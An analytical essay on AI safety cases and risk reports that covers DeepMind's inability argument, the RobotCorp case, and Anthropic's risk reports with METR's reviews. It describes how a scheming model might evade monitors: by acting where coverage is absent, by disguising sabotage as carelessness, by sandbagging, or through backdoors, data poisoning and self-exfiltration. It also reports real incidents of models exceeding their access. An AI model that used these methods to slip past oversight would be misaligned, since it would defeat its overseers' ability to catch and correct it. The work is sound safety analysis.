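    └── It lacks basic situational awareness
        ├── Evidence: eleven tests
        └── Defeater: the model may have underperformed on purpose
```

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. They praised DeepMind for this openness and for publishing its tests, but objected that it had not estimated the risk from these doubts or explained why that risk was acceptable.

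They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that the harm will happen. The three concerned DeepMind's reliance on tests, its reliance on human oversight, and its use of evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation.

### How much the tests show

The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably stealthy or situationally aware on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claims that matter to the safety case, which are that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness relevant to real deployment.

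One reason is that in nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with basic situational awareness would still fail any given test half the time. The chance of it failing every test would be about 1 in 2,000 with eleven independent tests, but 1 in 8 with three. This objection is strong, and DeepMind could answer it by writing more varied tests.

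Another limitation is that DeepMind mainly tested the model alone, in single sessions. A deployed agent has tools, memory and instructions, and may learn about its surroundings over weeks. Its actions may also look harmless individually but do damage in sequence. These differences are a good reason to test the whole agent, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done much better under those conditions.

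The reviewers also object that DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model would need some situational awareness to hide that awareness, so low scores alone can't show that it has none. The reviewers list the lack of a proof against sandbagging among the gaps, but no one could provide such a proof. DeepMind could, however, have tried extra training on worked examples, which often recovered the hidden skills of the password-locked models.

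Their most general objection is that black-box testing, which looks only at behaviour, can't justify a high-stakes deployment by itself. They note that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion independent tests without a failure. Even showing a probability of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests. However, the objection is stronger against claims about how often a model will misbehave than against claims about what it can do. A model that keeps failing easy versions of a task probably can't do the hard version, and it takes far fewer than a billion trials to find that out.

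### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the need for stealth

The objection to the first premise weakens the case more. The reviewers found that the "threat modelling and examples" supporting the stealth requirement consisted of a short paragraph of assertion. One of the two sources cited for the expert consensus on situational awareness also describes alignment failures that don't require situational awareness.

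The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, the people responsible had access to an important system, and ordinary controls failed. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike case fully meets their definition.

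Whether accidents by honest staff count against DeepMind's claim depends on whether that claim covered only deliberate, covert harm. Its paper mostly discusses harm through scheming, but its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The reviewers understood from DeepMind's clarification that it had chosen this wider wording on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The accidents are good counter-examples to that assumption.

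The accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, because the people involved had nothing to hide, whereas a schemer has to avoid suspicion as well as get a bad change through. But they do show that a schemer might succeed by looking careless. If a dangerous but undisguised change got past review one time in 1,000, a model that made 200 such "mistakes" would have an 18% chance of getting at least one through. Someone would probably become suspicious after dozens of rejected changes from one agent, but it might take much longer if many copies of the model worked for different teams and nobody compared their mistakes. The model would need some stealth, but perhaps far less than the best human saboteurs have.

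A case that the reviewers mention only briefly is better evidence on this point. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a fairly junior trader deliberately hid enormous unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. DeepMind could reply that he was one of the exceptionally skilled people its premise allows for, since he knew the bank's controls well from an earlier job there. But DeepMind never defined "top human-level stealth" precisely, and if everyone who succeeds counts as exceptional, no evidence could contradict the premise.

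The reviewers also object that the deployment can make up for a missing capability. A prompt might tell a model with little situational awareness which systems it can reach and who checks them. A model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore want DeepMind to show that both capabilities are missing, not just one. That would help if the deployment can make up for one missing capability but not both, though not against the accidents that begin with an employee's mistake, since these require neither capability.

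### Oversight and the organisation behind the tests

The second counter-case is against the assumption that oversight works as well on an AI as on an employee. The reviewers point out that an AI can work faster than people can respond and produce more than they can read. Many copies of one model can also make the same mistake at once. In DeepMind's decision sabotage test, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time.

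This objection is convincing, because the required level of stealth comes directly from the comparison with employees. However, some differences between an AI and an employee make the AI easier to oversee. A company can record everything an agent does and often read its reasoning, which it can't do with staff. Google found 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the output. These figures are a reason not to assume that overseeing an AI is always harder than overseeing a person, though they don't show that the reasoning would reveal a scheme. DeepMind needed to measure how well its reviewers and monitors catch deliberate sabotage by an AI, but its safety case contained no such measurement.

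The third counter-case is that tests of a model aren't enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it. The reviewers want evidence that changes to the model trigger new tests, that the model can't tamper with the test software, that someone has the authority to stop a deployment, and that safety staff are competent. Most of this is a request for more evidence, not a specific reason to think Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The point about changes to the model is more concrete. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran the stealth and situational awareness tests on a similar earlier version, and relied on its finding that the final version's capabilities had not materially changed. DeepMind's case was also meant to cover immediate successors for four months, while the company was working to improve abilities, such as planning, that make a model both more useful and better at scheming.

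The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve Gemini 2.5 or published it only as research, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Their criticisms would be too harsh for an early proposal about how to test models. But the stricter standard is more appropriate now that the Gemini 3 Pro report has relied on the same reasoning to dismiss a risk of severe harm.

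### The August 2026 restatement

Barrett and colleagues' RobotCorp exercise shows what happened when another group tried to build on DeepMind's case. They replaced the undefined "severe harm" with a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Their main claim is that the coding agent has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing such harm through its use over the next three months. They divide this allowance among the possible causes:

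| Cause | Maximum probability |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |

The three limits add up to one in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues argue only that the scheming limit is met and leave the other two to separate safety cases. Their division is incomplete, because they allot the full scheming limit of one in 40,000 to scheming through the robots' code. That leaves nothing for an agent that does damage elsewhere, such as through the company's finance systems.

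For the robots' code, they keep DeepMind's inability argument but add physical limits on the robots and checks on the code. They drop the assumption that oversight works as well on AIs as on people, because no measurement could disprove it. Instead, they assume that the agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes. The checks must catch a set share of the harmful changes that testers plant, with a false alarm rate the team can tolerate.

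This is a clear improvement because a company can run that test and could fail it. The planned checks also address specific ways the argument could fail. Software would search the agent's full history for attacks split across several changes, and reviewers would first check the agent's work without seeing its explanation.

Their table lists 18 defeaters, with the claim each one threatens, its status and its severity. Eleven concern the inability argument, and 17 remain unresolved. One of the most serious is that the checks might all fail for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues treat open defeaters as a guide to where the case needs more work, not as proof that it will fail.

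The numbers are the least justified part of the case. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no derivation for the one-in-10,000 target. The team member who assessed what the decision-maker would need to understand recorded no understanding of where the figure came from, and noted that the decision depended on it. The case also doesn't specify what share of planted changes the checks must catch, and the evidence for the new checks has not yet been gathered.

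An invented example shows how demanding the target could be. Suppose the agent is scheming and submits ten harmful changes in three months, and the physical limits stop 99% of the faults that reach a robot. If p is the chance that a harmful change gets past the code checks, and the physical limits fail independently of those checks, the company needs

$$10 \times p \times 0.01 \le \frac{1}{40{,}000} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 0.025\%$$

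The checks would have to catch 99.975% of harmful changes. By the rule of three, the company would need to plant about 12,000 changes and miss none. If it could quickly and reliably suspend the agent after catching one harmful change, the agent would get only about one attempt. The acceptable miss rate would then rise to 0.25%, and about 1,200 planted changes would be enough.

Barrett and colleagues expect to remove the inability argument from the next version of their case. They also think such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. They point to a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They think the agent showed both stealth and situational awareness.

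## Arguing from several partial links: Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

DeepMind's safety case relied on the model lacking one capability, so a single good counter-example seriously weakened it. Anthropic's risk reports rely on several links instead. The company argues, without claiming proof, that its models probably have no dangerous aims, and that if they did, it would probably notice and limit the harm.

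Suppose the payments company is 90% sure that its agent would not attempt sabotage, 90% sure that its checks would catch an attempt, and 90% sure that it could recover the money. If these judgements fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. If a reviewer completely refuted one of them, that chance would rise only to one in 100. As with the links of a pathway, though, much of this protection disappears if a single fact could make all three wrong. In Anthropic's argument, the most important such fact is whether its models have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could secretly undermine the oversight used to judge and restrain them.

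### From the pilot report to the August 2026 report

Anthropic (2025) first tried this approach in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, published in October 2025. It considered nine pathways and rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic prepared a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Later that month, Anthropic published its first report under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. It planned to publish such a report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those used only by its own staff, and addresses automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk as well as sabotage. For each risk, Anthropic considers both how much its own models add to the danger from other developers' models and how large the danger would be if every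 developer had similar models and practices.

The February report defines sabotage broadly, as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Even an innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting can count. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the probability of such a catastrophe by at least half, for example from 4% to 6%.

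Four claims about Opus 4.6 supported the February rating:

1. Anthropic had reasons to expect no dangerous goals even before it tested the model. These were its experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing subtly misaligned models on purpose.
2. An alignment assessment found no dangerous goal that the model pursued consistently, and only limited misbehaviour in particular contexts.
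3. The model could not have undermined that assessment.
4. The model had a limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and to carry out long software tasks.

A clean assessment means little if the model could have faked it, so the third claim had to draw on many kinds of evidence. Anthropic tested whether the model could commit sabotage unnoticed or hide messages in ordinary text. It also examined whether the model's written reasoning matched what it did, the model's internal activity, and the opportunities for copies of the model to work together. The second claim also needed evidence that the assessment still measured what it was meant to. Test material can leak into training data, and a model trained until it passes a test may learn to pass while keeping the fault the test was meant to detect.

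In April, Anthropic published an update for the more capable Mythos Preview. The update gave separate overall assessments of alignment and monitoring, and analysed how effective Anthropic's monitoring was.

By the August report, the argument had moved from what the models could do to what they could do without anyone noticing. None of the report's eight main claims about misalignment is that the models are bad at long tasks, which would have been hard to defend. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff made heavy use of an unreleased model called Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

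This also changes the opportunity link. In February, Anthropic thought serious sabotage was very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex work and people closely reviewed everything the models did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with as little supervision as senior staff. As models do important technical work with less supervision, the argument depends more on their aims and on the monitoring.

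### The eight pathways

The February report reduced the nine pathways to eight, and the August report also assesses eight. The second column of the table gives a simple example of each February pathway.

| Pathway | What a model might do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Do slightly poor work on a large number of safety projects |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Falsify the results of one important test |
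| Code backdoors | Leave a hidden weakness that a later model could exploit |
| Poisoned training data | Write training examples that pass on a hidden aim |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to outside computers and run there |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep an unauthorised copy running inside the company |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Corrupt research at a company that uses the model |
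| Decision sabotage in governments | Give officials misleading advice |

The first four are mostly precursor pathways, in which the harm comes through a later model. The sabotage would not cause a visible catastrophe when it happened, so the absence of visible damage is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Self-exfiltration, by contrast, would be a distinct event that security staff could look for.

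The pathways also differ in how easily the company could undo the harm. Engineers can remove a backdoor if they find it before a later model uses it, but they can't recall a copy of a model that has already escaped.

### Three kinds of misalignment

The August report divides the risk from misalignment into three parts.

**Known misalignment** is bad behaviour that Anthropic has already found, such as getting around a restriction in order to finish a task.

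**Unknown pervasive misalignment** is misalignment that no one has discovered and that affects the model's behaviour in most situations. For example, a payments agent might always prefer changes that give AI systems more control.

**Unknown context-dependent misalignment** is also undiscovered, but appears only in some circumstances. The same agent might behave well for everyone except one supplier.

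For each kind, the risk is the probability that the misalignment is present, times the harm expected if it is, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is the sum over the three kinds:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{k} P(k) \times H(k) \times u(k)$$

Here k is the kind of misalignment, P is its probability, H is the expected harm and u is the unmitigated fraction. With invented figures for the payments company:

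| Kind | Probability | Harm if present | Unmitigated | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | $20 million | 10% | $2 million |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | $200 million | 10% | $2 million |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.5% | $2 billion | 50% | $5 million |

Pervasive misalignment contributes the most to the risk even though it is the least likely. Known misalignment is certain to be present, so one can only argue that its harm is small or that the safeguards work.

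The division is useful because the three kinds need different evidence. Another audit can help find an unknown fault, but it does nothing about a fault the company has already found and decided to tolerate. A developer that looked only for secret plots could miss the ordinary recklessness in the first row.

The boundary between the last two kinds can shift after testing ends. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a fault could spread between copies of a model that share memory or other stored information. One copy might go wrong in an unusual situation and leave notes that influence the copies that read them. If the number of affected copies doubled each week, one would become about 1,000 in ten weeks. An assessment before release would not detect this because the misalignment would not yet be pervasive. Redwood says the Mythos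 risk report is the only company report to have discussed the problem explicitly, and expects the risk to grow as companies let models retain more information between tasks.

### The eight claims

The wording of Anthropic's claims shows how much confidence the company places in each:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
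4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from unknown context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

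Claims 2 to 6 supply the terms of the formula. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic combines its strongest statement about probability, "very unlikely", with its weakest about mitigation, "somewhat likely". This combination is sensible. A model with one consistent aim could prepare over many tasks, and any copies of it that help monitor its work may share that aim. Occasional misbehaviour is easier to contain but much harder to rule out.

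Claim 7 is needed because the formula covers only harms somebody has thought of. Claim 8 deals with the possibility that someone deliberately gives a model a hidden aim. An argument that ordinary training rarely produces such aims by accident does little to rule this out.

Claim 3 has four lines of support:

| Evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about unknown pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
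| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training the models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

None of the four lines of evidence supports "very unlikely" by itself. They all bear on one fact, like the three skin allergy tests, so an analyst should combine them using likelihood ratios. Suppose the analyst starts from even odds and gives the first and last lines a ratio of 4 each in favour of safety, and the middle two a ratio of 2 each. If the lines are independent, the combined ratio is 4 × 2 × 2 × 4, or 64, and the probability of misalignment falls from 50% to 1.5%. If the audits of earlier models had the same blind spot as the audit of the current ones, so that the two lines together warrant a ratio of only 4 instead of 16, the combined ratio is 16 and the probability of misalignment is about 6%.

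Whether "very unlikely" is justified therefore depends a good deal on how independent the four lines of evidence are. The study of the training process is probably the most independent, because researchers can examine what the training rewarded without relying on the model's behaviour in tests.

### What fails if the models have strong covert capabilities

Claim 1 supports most of the terms in the formula, though it isn't a term itself. The table shows what would happen to the other claims if Claim 1 were false.

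| Claim | If models have strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|
| 2. Known misalignment | The known misbehaviour may be the visible part of something worse |
| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment | The alignment assessment loses most of its value, while evidence about the training process mostly survives |
| 4. Unknown context-dependent misalignment | A model could behave badly only where it expects nobody to notice |
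| 5 and 6. Mitigation | Monitors may miss the acts they are meant to catch |
| 7. Threat modelling | The list of pathways survives, but judgements about which ones are feasible may not |
| 8. Deliberately engineered misalignment | An aim that somebody planted would be harder to find |

Experience with earlier models also keeps some of its value as evidence. If those models were too weak to deceive their testers, the tests of them were sound, and the only doubt is whether the results apply to a stronger successor.

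The clean alignment assessment shows the problem most clearly. Suppose there are 10,000 possible models, all consistent with what Anthropic knows before the assessment. Suppose also that 10% have strong covert capabilities and, independently, 5% are misaligned. (These numbers and the ones below are invented.) Then 450 misaligned models lack strong covert capabilities and 50 have them. The assessment detects 90% of the first group and none of the second, and it flags no aligned models.

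| Models | Before the assessment | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Misaligned, without covert capabilities | 450 | 45 |
| Misaligned, with covert capabilities | 50 | 50 |

A clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 5% to about 1%. But it rules out none of the covertly misaligned models, because they were as certain to produce a clean result as aligned models were. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore one, and the result provides no evidence for telling them apart.

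The assessment also changes which misaligned models the safeguards must deal with. Suppose monitoring prevents 90% of the harm from a misaligned model without covert capabilities, but only 10% of the harm from one with them. Then 18% of the harm from the original 500 misaligned models would get through, compared with 52% of the harm from the 95 that pass the assessment. Multiplying the 1% by 18% would understate the risk by almost a factor of three, because models with covert capabilities are more likely both to pass the assessment and to evade monitoring.

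If half of all models had strong covert capabilities instead of a tenth, the chance of misalignment after a clean result would be 2.8%, and 83% of the harm would get through. The combined risk would be about four and a half times as high, even though the assessment's findings would be the same.

The evidence for Claim 1 has its own weakness, since a model good enough at deception could pretend to be bad at it. In its February report, Anthropic considers whether sandbagging could distort its assessment of Opus 4.6, and also appeals to continuity with past models. If last year's model clearly couldn't deceive its testers and this year's is only slightly better, it would be surprising if the new model could suddenly hide everything. By that reasoning, the case should be easier to make for Model 2 than it was for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic saw Model 2 as a noticeable improvement on Mythos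 5 but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic recognises the limits of this. The August report lists four ways in which its argument about misalignment could go wrong:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.
- Capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it appears.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

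The first three would all weaken the argument from a clean assessment. They should therefore not count as three small, unrelated doubts.

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review could catch gaps in the reasoning, but it can't add much confidence on the central point, because Claude models that were misaligned and good at hiding it would probably write a reassuring review.

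### When the absence of incidents is evidence

Anthropic's earlier models have been used without any known catastrophe. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the company was to notice a problem, and one of the cyber-evaluation incidents shows that this likelihood can be lower than it seems. The incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic did not find it until August, so the February rating could not take it into account.

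*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic missed it again in July. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search, which relied on an AI agent, overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found them while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims.

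The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The wider search is fairly good evidence that no other break-in of this kind occurred, and far better evidence than a lack of complaints. An agent that attacks an outside system usually leaves network addresses in its transcript, and these models weren't trying to hide. The search is much weaker evidence about the eight pathways, since a model that did slightly poor safety research, for example, would leave nothing for the first scan to flag.

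### Catching one attempt out of many

Claim 5 is that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic divides it into four parts because the safeguards don't work equally well everywhere.

| Part | Threat | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Reversible harm from use inside Anthropic, other than diffuse sandbagging | Likely to be mitigated |
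| 5.2 | Diffuse sandbagging | Likely to be mitigated |
| 5.3 | Irreversible harm from use inside Anthropic | Likely to be mitigated |
| 5.4 | Harm from use outside Anthropic | Unlikely compared with internal use, and somewhat likely to be mitigated |

The safeguards include automated systems that review what models have done, checks on code before staff accept it, and restrictions on what models can reach. The argument for Claim 5.1 has four steps:

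1. To cause a catastrophe, the models would have to make repeated attempts.
2. Some of these attempts would take place where Anthropic monitors them.
3. The monitoring would detect at least one.
4. Anthropic would then mitigate the harm before it became catastrophic.

No single check has to be very good for this to work. Suppose that monitoring covers 80% of a model's activity and notices half of the bad acts it covers. It then catches any given attempt with a probability of 40%. If there are n attempts and the catches are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

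$$1 - (1 - 0.8 \times 0.5)^n$$

which is 40% for one attempt, 92% for five and 99.4% for ten. This is a real strength of the argument, and it suits context-dependent misalignment particularly well. Copies of a model that misbehave only now and then, in unrelated situations, are unlikely to coordinate their timing or avoid the same monitor.

Each step can still fail. One attempt may be enough to cause harm, as when Knight Capital released a single faulty update, and the chance of detecting a single attempt is only 40%. Anthropic handles irreversible harm separately for a similar reason, since a company can't learn from the first attempt if it does lasting damage.

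The second step fails if the attempts cluster where there is no monitoring. Coverage of 80% helps only if bad acts are as likely to occur in the covered 80% as elsewhere. A faulty setting can remove the monitoring from a whole group of agents, as happened on the sensitive computer cluster described in the August report. A model that knows something about the monitoring could also choose to act when it is unmonitored. If there is a 20% chance that every attempt falls in an unmonitored area, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts drops from 99.4% to about 80%.

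The third step fails if the monitor makes the same mistake each time. If a monitor clears the first transcript because of the excuse "this is only a simulation", it will clear the tenth for the same reason, so ten attempts give little more protection than one.

The fourth step depends on how soon people discover the act and whether they understand what happened. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. A backdoor that went unnoticed that long could spread into many other programs, and removing the copy someone found would not remove the rest. Staff also have to act on what they find, which is harder if they see it as an honest mistake by a useful model.

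Diffuse sandbagging doesn't fit the four steps, because it may involve no single act bad enough to detect. If a model makes each of 200 safety experiments slightly less informative, a reviewer who examined any one of them might find only mediocre work. It would be better to compare the model's average performance on safety research with its performance on similar work outside safety research than to look for a transcript that shows clear sandbagging.

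### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

The incidents bear most directly on Claim 2 of the formal argument, because they confirmed a suspected tendency towards recklessness and showed that it had reached real organisations. They also cast doubt on the alignment assessment behind Claim 3, since pre-release tests had given little warning of behaviour this serious. They are weaker evidence against Claim 1. A model that openly breaks into the wrong computer has shown that it is reckless and capable, but not that it can deceive the people watching it.

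The new rating looks more like a judgement about how far to trust the argument than a recalculation. Words such as "likely" and "low" leave wide room for such judgements. If "likely to be mitigated" means 95%, then 5% of the harm gets through, but the same wording could mean 70%, which would let through six times as much. Publishing a range for each term would let readers see whether the incidents had changed the estimate or only the confidence in it.

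It was reasonable to raise the rating without waiting for a full explanation. Anthropic did not publish its assessment of the UK AISI incident until late October, more than two months after the report. If a company waited to finish such an investigation before changing its rating, it would keep reassuring readers while it knew least about the incident.

Mowshowitz, whose objections to the biological weapons estimate appeared earlier, was at first sceptical of these reports but now thinks they are worth having. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he calls the August edition a moderately positive surprise, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He is assuming that the company isn't leaving out the worst. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had not requested an external review. The August report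 has a section on the scope of its redactions, but somebody outside the company would have to see the redacted parts to establish whether it has removed too much.

### What METR could see

METR has reviewed several of the reports, with very different levels of access.

| Date of review | Subject | Material available to METR |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and answers from many parts of the company |
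| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | February section on automated research | The material from March and further evidence |
| October 2026 | August section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | August section on automated research | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data |

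METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low, though one disagreement with the argument slightly reduced the reviewers' confidence. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team also reviewed the pilot. Anthropic removed text from the public version if it could help people misuse AI or was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit, and asked both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said that METR had no financial relationship with the company, and that both groups disagreed with parts of the report but accepted its conclusion.

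The March review affected the document it assessed. METR (2026) first assessed the February 11 version, then received a revised one on March 3 and wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. METR also had its own evidence, including an estimate of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete. With separate measurements like this, a reviewer can find errors in the facts as well as in the reasoning.

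The October 2026 review had a much narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on the internal report. Reviewers in that position can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but not whether the monitors work as described or whether the transcripts behind a summary support it. Since so much depends on Claim 1, a review of the reasoning alone leaves Anthropic to answer the most important factual question.

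Anthropic could also have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to the wording and improved a method in response to Anthropic's comments, but they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. The power to veto makes a published review less informative only if it influenced what the reviewers wrote. It matters mainly when no critical review appears, because readers shouldn't treat that absence as a good sign if the company could have blocked one.

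The terms were better in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers might still be unable to check the redacted facts.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

The May 2026 review covers a different danger, that AI could rapidly automate research and development. In its February report, Anthropic rated this risk "very low", mainly because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to do all the work involved. The report has five pages on the subject, compared with 45 on sabotage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but finds that the section didn't provide adequate evidence for it.

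This finding is more useful than simple agreement or disagreement. METR could reach the same conclusion using evidence that the section did not contain. A reader who trusts METR then has good reason to believe that the risk was low in February, but because of METR's judgement rather than the argument Anthropic published.

The distinction matters most when the next model arrives. Suppose the payments company says its agent is safe because it failed a difficult coding test, and an outside engineer agrees, but only because the agent has no access to the settlement code. If the company later grants that access, the engineer will no longer agree, but the company may still consider the agent safe because it still fails the test. If the engineer's endorsement had stated only the shared conclusion, readers would not have known that the two relied on different reasons.

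The argument about automated research also drew disagreement, though less of it. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at twice the pace of progress from before AI began to speed it up. In August, it said its models had not reached that threshold, but that it was less confident of this. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

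Both judgements can be correct, because an early-warning threshold should come well before serious danger. The low current risk supports the view that using the July models was acceptable, but those models may already have crossed the threshold, which is a reason to prepare for their successors now. A reader who saw only "METR agrees that the risk was low" would miss that reason.

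## Deciding whether the argument is good enough, and when it expires

The directors of the payments company have two estimates of the yearly risk of sabotage. Treating the four links as independent gives one in 10,000, and allowing for a 5% chance that the agent held back in every test gives one in 50. The directors will accept a risk of up to one in 1,000, so the agent passes on the first estimate and fails on the second.

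The directors can reach a decision without agreeing on the 5%. In the shared-cause model, the risk exceeds the limit once the chance that the tests mislead is above about one in 450, so they only need to judge whether the chance is lower than that. Models recognise tests so often that the directors couldn't reasonably assume it is lower unless someone had checked this particular agent, so the company should treat the agent as over the limit.

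### Where the limit comes from

Suppose the agent saves the company $5 million a year. A 0.5% yearly chance of losing $1 billion costs the same on average, so a company that cared only about average profit would accept any risk below 0.5%. The directors' limit is five times stricter. That seems reasonable, because a $1 billion loss could bankrupt the company, and the shops and cardholders who would also suffer get none of the savings.

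The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. This works best if they decide before seeing the risk estimate, since afterwards they can always set the limit just above it.

Someone must also have the authority to reject the argument. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Those leaders are also responsible for the company's revenue, so the check on their decisions depends a good deal on how active the committee is.

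### One failure per billion hours, or "low"

Murray and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours. The payments company's limit works out to one loss per 8.8 million hours of operation, more than 100 times looser.

A number like this can be misleading if its scope isn't stated. The aviation limit applies to each type of failure, so an aircraft with 100 such types, all exactly at the limit, could suffer a catastrophe every ten million hours. It can also be unclear how reliable the number is. Nobody can fly three billion hours to check a new design, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and the chance that backups fail together, and the result is only as accurate as those inputs.

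Anthropic now rates the risk from misalignment as "low", but such a rating doesn't specify the size of the risk. One reader may take it to mean one in 100, while another may take it to mean one in 100,000.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions. If a company states no limit on risk, its choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders can't easily see that limit or notice when the company loosens it. One of the researchers had helped propose a framework that the criteria draw on, and several companies have since revised their policies, so the exact scores matter less than the fact that all 12 were low.

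OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific about severity. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but it doesn't state what probability of such an incident would be too high.

The payments company's directors would learn most from a range given with the main reason it is so wide, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 50, depending mostly on whether the agent recognised our tests". They could then see what to investigate next, which they couldn't from "low" or "2%".

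### Absolute risk and added risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of the harm once a model is in use. Added risk is that chance minus the chance of the harm if the developer held the model back.

Suppose criminals already have AI models that give them a 2% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion cyberattack, and a new model of similar ability would raise this to 2.05%. A developer with a 0.1% limit could release the model if the limit applied to added risk, but not if it applied to absolute risk.

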